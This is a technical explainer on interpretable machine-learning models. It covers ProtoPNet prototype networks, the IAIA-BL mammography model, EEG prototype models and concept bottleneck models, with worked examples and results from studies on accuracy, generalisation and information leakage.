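
A prototype network scores a new image by how closely its parts match prototypes, which are stored pieces of training examples. It bases its answer on these comparisons, and it can use the features it learns only to make them. A birdwatcher may identify a sparrow in a similar way, by pointing out that its head and wing bars look like those in a field guide.

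Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and presented it at a conference in 2019. They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, using only the species names as labels, without marking the heads or wings.

### From patches to a vote

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of 128, 256 or 512 features. Each prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

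The network calculates the squared distance, d, between each prototype and every patch. If the lists held only two numbers, a patch with features (0.80, 0.30) and a prototype with features (0.70, 0.20) would have a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A formula turns this distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 patches, so the score measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the photograph. For each species, the network multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other.

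Suppose a network has only two species and three prototypes, ε is 0.0001, and the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Points for clay-coloured sparrow | Points for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 0.02 | 3.9 | 3.9 | −2.0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow's wing | 0.10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Brewer's sparrow's head | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
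| Total | | | 5.6 | −1.7 |

In an example from Chen and colleagues' network, a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow. The network adds up the scores for each species, and converting these totals into probabilities gives 99.9% for the clay-coloured sparrow. Anyone can check the sum and see that the head contributed the most.

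### Making each prototype a real piece of a photograph

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. One pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of the image's species, and the other pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, which may not match any real image.

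The second stage replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. If a prototype is at (0.68, 0.23) and the nearest real patch has features (0.70, 0.20), the prototype becomes (0.70, 0.20). The program can then show that patch to the user as a picture of the prototype. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, replacements that move the prototypes only slightly don't change predictions that were already correct and confident.

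The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "it must be this species because it isn't that one". With the negative weights at zero, the totals in the example would be 6.3 and 1.5, and the probability would be 99.2%.

The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable. Its final step is a simple weighted sum, the sum uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes represent real parts of the data. The points in the explanation are therefore the ones that determined the answer, which isn't guaranteed for an attribution map made afterwards.

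But this applies only to the last steps, because the convolutional network that produces the features is as hard to follow as any other. A high score doesn't show whether two heads matched because of their colour, outline or texture. The features of a patch can also depend on a much wider area than the rectangle shown to the user, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values.

The effect of adding prototypes on accuracy depended on the convolutional network. On cropped bird photographs, it raised VGG-19's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.0% but lowered ResNet-152's from 81.5% to 78.0%, the largest loss among the six networks tested. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%, about as good as some of the best models of the time, but a user would have three times as many prototypes to check.

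These tests used photographs from the same collection as the training set, so they don't show whether prototypes prevent shortcuts. Some prototypes were pieces of background. Chen and colleagues could remove these automatically because the patches most similar to them came from several species. However, this check would miss a background that appeared with only one species. If only one species appeared over water, the patches most similar to a water prototype would all come from that species, and the network would keep the prototype as a shortcut.

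### Judging a breast mass by its margin

This weakness mattered more in mammography. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) began by trying plain ProtoPNet on breast masses. It had high validation accuracy, but some of its prototypes for a cancerous-looking margin were patches of healthy tissue. People could see this problem by looking at the prototypes, but the training did nothing to prevent it.

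Their own model, IAIA-BL, follows the order in which a radiologist might reason. It first classifies the margin, or edge, of the mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards, which is common in invasive cancer). It then calculates a malignancy score from the three margin scores alone:

malignancy = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

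Another formula turns the result into a probability. The researchers trained this step last and separately, so that the malignancy labels could not influence how the network classified margins.

To classify the margin, the network compares patches with prototypes as ProtoPNet does, but it averages the nine highest similarities out of 196 instead of keeping only the highest. This suits a margin, which runs all the way round a mass.

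The main addition is the fine-annotation loss, an explanation penalty based on a radiologist's outline of the relevant part of the margin. It penalises similarity outside the outline for prototypes of the correct margin type, and similarity anywhere in the image for prototypes of the other types. The penalty for each prototype is the square root of the sum of the squared similarities.

Suppose an image has four regions, with the first two inside the outline, and a prototype's similarities to the four regions are 5, 1, 2 and 0. If the prototype belongs to the correct type, the penalty is √(2² + 0²) = 2. If it belongs to another type, the penalty is √(5² + 1² + 2² + 0²), or about 5.5.

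The similarities shown on the map also determine the network's answer, so this penalty is harder to evade than one on gradients or attention. Training can't lower a patch's similarity on the map while leaving it high in the vote. Training could still evade the penalty if the features of a patch inside the outline contained information from outside the outline.

The data were 1,136 mammogram images from 484 patients at Duke University. The researchers excluded masses with hidden margins or one rare margin type, which left 516 images, including 78 for testing. A radiologist outlined the relevant margin on only 30 images. The others had a box around the whole mass, and the loss penalised similarity outside the box.

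The researchers compared IAIA-BL with plain ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, a standard convolutional network without prototypes. The last two columns show what they call activation precision, the share of the most highlighted 5% of the image that fell inside the radiologist's marks. The VGG-16 figures in those columns come from two versions of Grad-CAM.

| Model | AUC for margin type | Agreement with the annotator (κ) | Inside the box | Inside the detailed outline |
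|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.74 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 0.64 | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 | 0.74 | 45–53% | 21–24% |

Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. IAIA-BL's κ of 0.74 is higher than the 0.48 to 0.65 that earlier studies found between radiologists, but the comparison is biased in the model's favour because one radiologist labelled the margins in both the training and test images, so the model could learn that person's habits. VGG-16 agreed with the radiologist equally well.

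IAIA-BL predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists' estimates. With only 75 test images, the margins of error overlap. The radiologists had more information than the model, but they used ordinary monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities. A better estimate would rarely change a patient's care, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%. Barnett and colleagues therefore present the model as an aid that a radiologist can check and overrule.

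### The same model at two other sites

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the trained models on mammograms from Emory University (58 patients) and from iCAD, a company that makes cancer-detection software (207 patients). They also retrained VGG-16 to correct a bug in the earlier comparison.

| Measure | Model | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
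|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for margin type | IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Activation precision (box) | IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| | VGG-16, better Grad-CAM version | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

IAIA-BL's most similar patches stayed on the mass at every site, but its ability to classify margins fell as much as the other models' did. For indistinct margins at Emory, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Some of this drop may reflect the labels, because several radiologists labelled the margins at the new sites and radiologists often disagree about margins. The boxes at Emory were looser, which makes high activation precision easier.

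The malignancy labels came from biopsies, so the malignancy results are more reliable. The AUC fell between the Duke and Emory sets, from 0.84 to 0.74 for IAIA-BL, from 0.88 to 0.69 for ProtoPNet and from 0.88 to 0.80 for VGG-16. The iCAD set had only two benign masses, too few for a useful AUC. With thresholds chosen at Duke, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 each found 26 of the 27 cancers at Emory, but IAIA-BL raised false alarms on 65 of the 76 benign cases and VGG-16 on 43.

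Moffett and colleagues conclude that restricting a model to the relevant part of an image isn't enough to make it work at other hospitals, and the results support this. They also conclude that the background can't explain IAIA-BL's failure, since its activation precision stayed high. This is less certain, because the activation map shows only the position of each matching patch, and the features at that position can depend on an area up to 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image.

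In an early trial by Barnett and colleagues, adding 100 pixels of surrounding tissue on each side of the box around each lesion raised the AUC for spiculated margins on a public dataset from 0.64 to 0.80. They suspected that the original boxes had cut off part of the margin, but the surrounding tissue itself could also have helped. Covering that tissue and running the model again would test more directly whether the model relies on it.

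The two papers also differ on details of the model. Moffett and colleagues count 15 images with detailed outlines instead of 30, and they say indistinct margins raise the chance of cancer, although the 2021 formula gives them a negative weight. A radiologist can at least see that weight and question it, which would be impossible with VGG-16. A follow-up, *Fine Annotation Loss and Top-k Analysis in Interpretable Models for Breast Cancer* (Kim, Barnett and colleagues, 2026), extends the approach to all five standard margin types.

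### When people don't see the similarity

A "this looks like that" explanation is useful only if the user and the network agree on what looks alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether they agree by training ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with three convolutional networks.

In one experiment, researchers started with a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They searched for a change to the pixels, of at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that would move the match elsewhere. After the change, which was invisible to people, the prototype matched the bird's stomach with higher similarity than it had matched the head. The network still classified the species correctly.

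Nobody would make such a change by accident, but the other experiment is closer to what happens in a hospital. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the species at random and saved their training photographs with strong JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The network could then use compression as a shortcut to help predict the species. For test images from these species, the prototypes matched sensible parts of the bird, but the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell when the researchers supplied uncompressed versions of the same images.

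A user who saw one bird's head matched with another's would have had no reason to suspect the compression. Outlining the head would not have helped, because the compression also left traces inside the outline, just as the beam direction affected the marked parts of the chest X-rays. Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a warning and don't reject prototypes altogether. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

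In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked nearly 1,000 participants to judge such explanations from four methods: ProtoPNet, a related tree of prototypes called ProtoTree, and two methods that produce heat maps. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In one test, they used only the explanations to pick the correct prediction from four options and were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their ratings of how well image parts matched the prototypes also differed from the networks' scores.

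The participants weren't bird experts, and the researchers simplified ProtoPNet's display to show mainly the matching parts. An expert with the full table of points might do better. But the full explanation has ten prototypes for a single species, each with a source image, a heat map, a score and a weight, and the researchers simplified it because of the results of pilot tests.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users could easily guess the class from ProtoPNet's prototypes when given ten options, but they rated only 27% of the prototypes as fully useful for identifying it.

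*This Looks Like Those* (2023) suggests showing several patches for each prototype, so that the user can work out what they have in common. If three patches show red heads of different shapes, the prototype probably stands for the colour. Users still have to guess what a prototype represents, but the extra patches make this easier. In a user study, people scored 62.1% with this method and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, a score not significantly better than guessing.

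### Comparing brain recordings

Barnett and Rudin, who had helped design ProtoPNet, later applied prototypes to electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify EEG from intensive-care patients as a seizure, one of four potentially harmful seizure-like patterns, or something else. The dataset had 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients, labelled by 124 people. Pairs of labellers agreed only 52% of the time on average, so the researchers used the majority vote as each sample's label.

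Each prototype in the EEG network is a whole 50-second recording instead of a patch. Some prototypes belong to two classes, because many recordings fall between two classes. The network started from the parameters of an existing black-box model and then outperformed it. Its average AUC was 0.91 on the original hospital's data and 0.85 on data from another hospital, a much smaller drop than the mammography models had. The EEG network had about 100 times as much data as those models.

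Eight medical workers, none of them EEG specialists, then classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. One group had the model's help the first time and the other group had it the second time, so practice alone couldn't explain the result. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight improved. They took 25 seconds per recording without help and 32 with it.

The help was a similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's predictions. Users always received both, so the study can't show how much the prototype contributed. Someone who ignored the prototype and copied the model's top prediction might have improved just as much. The researchers had also chosen recordings on which the experts largely agreed, so the gain could differ on disputed ones.

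Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician must still infer how much qualities such as the height of the waves contributed to a match. They suggest including such qualities explicitly in future models. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, including Barnett and Rudin, did this in ProtoEEG-kNN, a model described in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025). The model checks one-second recordings for brief spikes that are a sign of epilepsy.

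For each of 37 channels, the model compares two recordings by their learned features, signal range, variance, and frequencies. A term in the loss prevents the learned features from dominating the total. The model also weights each channel by running a spike detector on that channel alone, so a user can see where on the scalp the match was strongest.

The researchers first trained a ProtoPNet to learn the features, then discarded its prototypes and compared each new recording with every training example. Each example's label is the share of eight experts who saw a spike in it, and the prediction is the average label of the ten most similar examples. If five of those have a label of 1 and five have a label of 0.5, the prediction is 0.75.

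Five EEG specialists tested the matches by ranking four candidates for each of 100 recordings, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the candidates. One candidate was a random recording with the same label. Deep kNN, an older method, also compares an input with all the training examples, using only learned features.

| Method | Accuracy at detecting spikes | How often experts ranked its match first |
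|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.2% | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN | 77.2% | 37.0% |
| ProtoPNet adapted to EEG | 80.2% | 5.2% |
| Random recording with the same label | – | 10.4% |

The adapted ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as the new model, but experts preferred a random recording to its match twice as often as they did with the new model. Its predictions depended on those matches, so the explanations were faithful in that sense, but the experts didn't consider the matches similar to the inputs.

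It isn't clear how much the readable measurements helped. Removing them and the channel weights left accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.1%. The researchers show examples in which the matches were worse without them, but the experts ranked only the complete model. Much of its lead over the adapted ProtoPNet may have come from having over 12,000 training recordings to choose from, since Deep kNN also had them and came second.

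## Predicting through named concepts, from 2020

A prototype shows which known case an input resembles, but the user has to work out what the two have in common. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. IAIA-BL similarly classified the margin of a breast mass and then calculated malignancy from the margin scores.

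Researchers had tried predicting through named concepts on faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained to predict labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with a simple method. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept.

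### Two stages and two losses

The first stage, the concept predictor g, turns an image x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x). The second, the label predictor f, turns those values into a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training image must have a label y and concept annotations c, but the trained model can make predictions from an image alone.

The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from c, and the label loss measures how far ŷ is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

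- Independent training: g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- Joint training: g and f learn together by minimising label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

In the first two, the labels never affect g. In joint training they do, so g can shift its concept values to make the label easier to predict. A large λ limits this by penalising inaccurate concept values more heavily.

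One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for the severity of arthritis. Radiologists use the ten concepts in this test, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to decide the grade. The other test used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts such as wing colour. The bird annotations were unreliable, so for each concept the researchers gave every bird the majority annotation for its species.

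| Training | Knees: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Labels only | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, predicting through concepts slightly improved the results, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird task, predicting through concepts lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

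Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to see when concepts should help. Take k concepts and d input features, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. For large training sets, the excess error (the part above the lowest possible error) of an independent model, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

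With ten concepts, 1,000 features and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the formula gives 0.1. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people can annotate them more reliably than the label. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is only a guide.

The researchers also tested how much the models relied on the background. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models. The concept models relied less on the background because many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" appears on many backgrounds in training and is less tied to any one of them than a species is. They still relied on it to some extent, as their error was about twice that on ordinary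 photographs.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a label predictor calculates the knee grade as 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spurs, and g predicts a value of 2 for each concept. The predicted grade is 2.2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2 without any retraining.

When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with their true values, the error on the knee data fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did best once all ten concepts were correct, because their label predictor had learned from true concepts. Without corrections, they did slightly worse than the other models, because their label predictor received imperfect concept predictions from g.

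Correcting the predicted concepts doesn't always help. In a joint model with a λ of 0.01 on the knee data, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The label predictor had evidently learned to use the concept values in a way that didn't match their names.

A correction also changes only the model's prediction, so it can't show that a concept causes the label. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

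These corrections came from the dataset's own annotations. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, simulated less reliable helpers. They built a benchmark from cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, and set the rule by which body parts determine the type. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with seven concepts from the true rule, when a program corrected only the robots whose predicted type seemed likely to change:

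| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

The expert helped more by checking one concept than by checking them all, because each extra answer could introduce a mistake. The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time about knees. Knees needed correction most often because they were barely visible in the small images given to the concept predictor. When the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers about knees and changed nothing else, their results swapped too.

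### How a concept value can hold more than its name

Crows and blackbirds both have black wings. Suppose g gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9 for every crow and 0.7 for every blackbird. Both are above 0.5, so the concept prediction is correct for every bird. But the label predictor can predict "crow" when the probability is above 0.8 and "blackbird" when it is below, and so distinguish the two species using a concept they share. Information that a predicted concept carries beyond the meaning of its name is called leakage.

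Joint training rewards a model for using a concept's predicted value to tell the two species apart. The concept loss is 0.11 at a value of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.7, so the lower value adds 0.25 to the concept loss for each blackbird. Koh and colleagues multiplied the concept loss by a λ of 0.01 for the birds, which reduces that increase to 0.0025. If the two species are equally common and nothing else separates them, telling them apart can lower the label loss by up to 0.69.

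Leakage can also make a true correction harmful. If a user confirms that a blackbird's wing is black, the program replaces 0.7 with a value close to 1, and the label predictor now predicts "crow".

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if they are unrelated, and one bit if A settles a question with two equally likely answers. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's value, and Y for the label. Then

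concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In a set with equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, the true answer to "black wing" is always yes, so it contains no information about the species. The predicted value contains one bit of information about the species, all of it concept-task leakage. If every blackbird also has a yellow beak and no crow does, the predicted value also contains one bit about beak colour, which is inter-concept leakage.

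### Two experiments that exposed it

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models, each with only one concept. They compared these with a label predictor given the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck worked, the predicted concept should have been no more useful for predicting the label than the true one.

| Model | Error with one concept (average over the ten) | Error with all ten |
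|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Given the true concepts | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept predicted the grade far better than that concept's true value would allow, and nearly as well as a joint model with all ten. The model's value for that concept must have contained information about the grade that was unrelated to the named concept.

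Margeloiu and colleagues also made attribution maps for the bird concepts. Even with independent training, the map for wing pattern covered the whole bird and the map for leg colour missed the legs. The researchers suspect existing attribution methods may not suit these models. Another possible reason is that all birds of a species had the same annotations, so a network could recognise the species from a bird's head and infer the colour of its legs.

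Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe choice. But in their results, the sequential models also did at least as well as the true concept in all ten cases, and sequential training doesn't use the labels to train g.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed more clearly that leakage doesn't require joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

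The probabilities were informative because they depend on how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Digits of different shapes lie at different distances from it, so the probability partly reveals which digit the image shows. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information, and adding more of them increased the leakage. A user therefore can't conclude that a concept matters to the task just because its predicted value is useful.

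### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, as Havasi and colleagues did in 2022. The crow and the blackbird then both get a 1. But many rounded concepts can still carry a lot of information together, since 20 yes/no answers have about a million possible combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about the digits than they expected.

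Rounding also lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label was positive if at least two of three hidden numbers were above zero, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The label depends on the third number only when those two concepts have different values. The best possible AUC from the true concepts is therefore 0.875. A joint model reached 0.999 because its two concept values also contained information about the third number.

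**Extra unlabelled concepts** are meant to hold such information separately. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit, but it didn't consistently learn the missing concept, and the two named concepts still leaked. An unlabelled unit is also a side channel, a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel undermines correction. A user can change "black wing" to "no", but the side channel may still contain the wing colour.

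Another approach trains the model to produce uncorrelated concept values, but correlation measures only straight-line relationships. For example, a number spread evenly between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly. After this kind of training, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the values assigned to other concepts.

**Concept embeddings**, also from 2022, represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one. The model learns one list for "present" and another for "absent", and both can vary with the image. This can recover accuracy lost when concepts are missing, but a longer list can also allow more leakage.

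Human annotations are expensive, so many recent models have a language model write the list of concepts and a vision–language model score how well each phrase matches an image. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the phrases often make no difference. In several popular designs, both stages are linear. One matrix, W_c, turns the image features v into concept values, and another, W_f, turns these into scores for the classes:

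scores = W_f (W_c v) = (W_f W_c) v

The product of the two matrices is a single matrix that, with enough concepts, can equal the one an ordinary linear classifier would have learned, whatever the concepts are called. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, such models were more than 85% accurate with either terms from Roman law or random strings of letters as their concepts.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, so the two matrices no longer merge. Using random strings as concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, to near 60%. Guessing would score 1%, so a good deal of information must still have passed through the meaningless concepts. The step also made the model less accurate with sensible concepts, at 82.3% compared with 91.3% for an ordinary linear classifier. Training the model to imitate that classifier's outputs raised its accuracy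 to 85.5%, but the researchers warn that the imitation might encourage leakage.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether people can correct concepts that a vision–language model has labelled:

| Data | Who labelled the concepts | Accuracy without corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Vision–language model | 69.7% | 68.8% |
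| 25 bird species | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | Vision–language model | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The bird figures come from a single run, but the robot experiments showed the same pattern over ten runs. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the robot models' concept values with the same values rounded to yes or no. The rounding changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but a standard model with machine-labelled concepts still lost 11.3 points on the affected robots, compared with 14.7 points when it received the true values. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the extra information in the exact values.

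### Whether leakage is harmful

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage is a flaw in the basic design. The concept loss requires each value to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it doesn't prevent the value from containing other information too. In the worst case, a value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

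They think this also makes it unclear what a correction means. If the value for "black wing" varies with the rest of the image, no single value stands for "yes". Koh and colleagues had already faced this problem with the birds, where the label predictor in the sequential and joint models used unbounded scores instead of probabilities. To correct a concept, they replaced its score with the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" or the 5th percentile for "no".

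To address this, Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss based on the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping only the information relevant to a chosen target. For a yes/no concept, it penalises the squared distance between the concept's value and 3 for "yes" or −3 for "no". If the values are log-odds, the crow's 0.9 becomes 2.2 and the blackbird's 0.7 becomes 0.85. Their squared distances from 3 are 0.6 and 4.6, so training pulls both towards 3 and shrinks the difference between them. The method also adds random noise to each value, which makes any small remaining difference harder to use. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models are easier to interpret and to correct than earlier ones.

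The better this loss works, the more the model's accuracy depends on a complete list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are almost never complete and that few people would accept a large drop in accuracy in exchange for purer concepts. A model with no concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it can get that information some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls some leakage benign. Split each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction overwrites and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and write R for all the remainders together. Leakage is benign if

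I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The vertical bar means "once this is known", and −i means "all concepts except i". The first condition is that the remainders hold everything the image X reveals about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. The second is that what concept i adds to the prediction stays in the part a person can overwrite.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a label loss calculated after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. In the example, "black wing" becomes "yes" for both birds here, so the label predictor can't use the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. It has to find the difference between the species in the remainders, which the correction doesn't change. The second condition is too hard to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

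The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had a side channel of 500 unlabelled values and was trained with the new loss. The other was an independent model without a side channel.

| Measure | Independent model | Model with side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at naming the species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUC for predicting the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

Corrections still improved the model with the side channel, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model was with every concept correct. The two models also gave their largest weights to mostly the same concepts. On average, they shared 4.31 of their top five concepts for each species, compared with 4.45 for two independent models that differed only in their random seeds. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01.

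This is good evidence that a model with leakage can still respond sensibly to corrections, but we learn little from it about the evidence behind the extra 26 points of accuracy, which the user can't see. The overlap counts only the five largest weights for each species, and 500 small weights can add up to a lot. The side channel might contain useful evidence, like the lung texture in the earlier example, or a shortcut, like the hospital tag. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem for neural networks in general. They are the main concern for a developer who chose named concepts to control the evidence.

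### What leaked information did on unfamiliar robots

Skirzyński and colleagues' robots provide a small test of leaked information on data that differ from the training data. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the training robots had only six of the ten foot shapes. The researchers gave each of those six its own concept, as an annotator who had seen only the training robots might. None of these concepts meant "pointy", so a robot with a new foot shape was marked "no" on all six.

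In the test set, 40% of the robots had new shapes. Correcting every concept in a standard concept bottleneck model could not supply the missing one, and the model identified 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

A model with concept embeddings could compensate for the gap through leakage. Before any corrections, it was more accurate overall, at 85.8% compared with 77.6%. It had been trained with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers an approximate form of the new loss. But over four runs, its accuracy averaged 90.5% on familiar foot shapes and only 75.6% on new ones.

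A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of robots with new foot shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones almost perfectly. When the researchers trained it on familiar robots instead, its accuracy on the new ones ranged from 30% to 90% across runs. The embeddings therefore contained information about the new shapes, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the old ones couldn't reliably use.

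### A low leakage score for concepts that went unused

Skirzyński and colleagues also trained four architectures once each on the same incomplete concepts and measured their leakage. The scores measure how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the label, or about each other, than the true concepts do. ProbCBM represents each concept as a range of possible embeddings, and ECBM scores how well concepts and labels fit together.

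| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM appears almost free of leakage only because its label doesn't come from its concepts. Until someone makes a correction, it predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image and predicts the concepts alongside. The leakage measures cover only the concept values, not the path that determines the label.

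ECBM switches to predicting from the concepts as soon as a user changes one. Correcting up to one concept with its true value lowered ECBM's average accuracy from 74.0% to 72.5%. Correcting up to three brought it to 74.5%, and correcting all of them raised it to 84.3%. Replacing ECBM's concept predictions with rounded versions of the same predictions lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 6 points. The standard model, which had about 30 times as much concept-task leakage, lost no accuracy in the same test.

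## Learning how experts read a slide, scan or heart trace, from 2021

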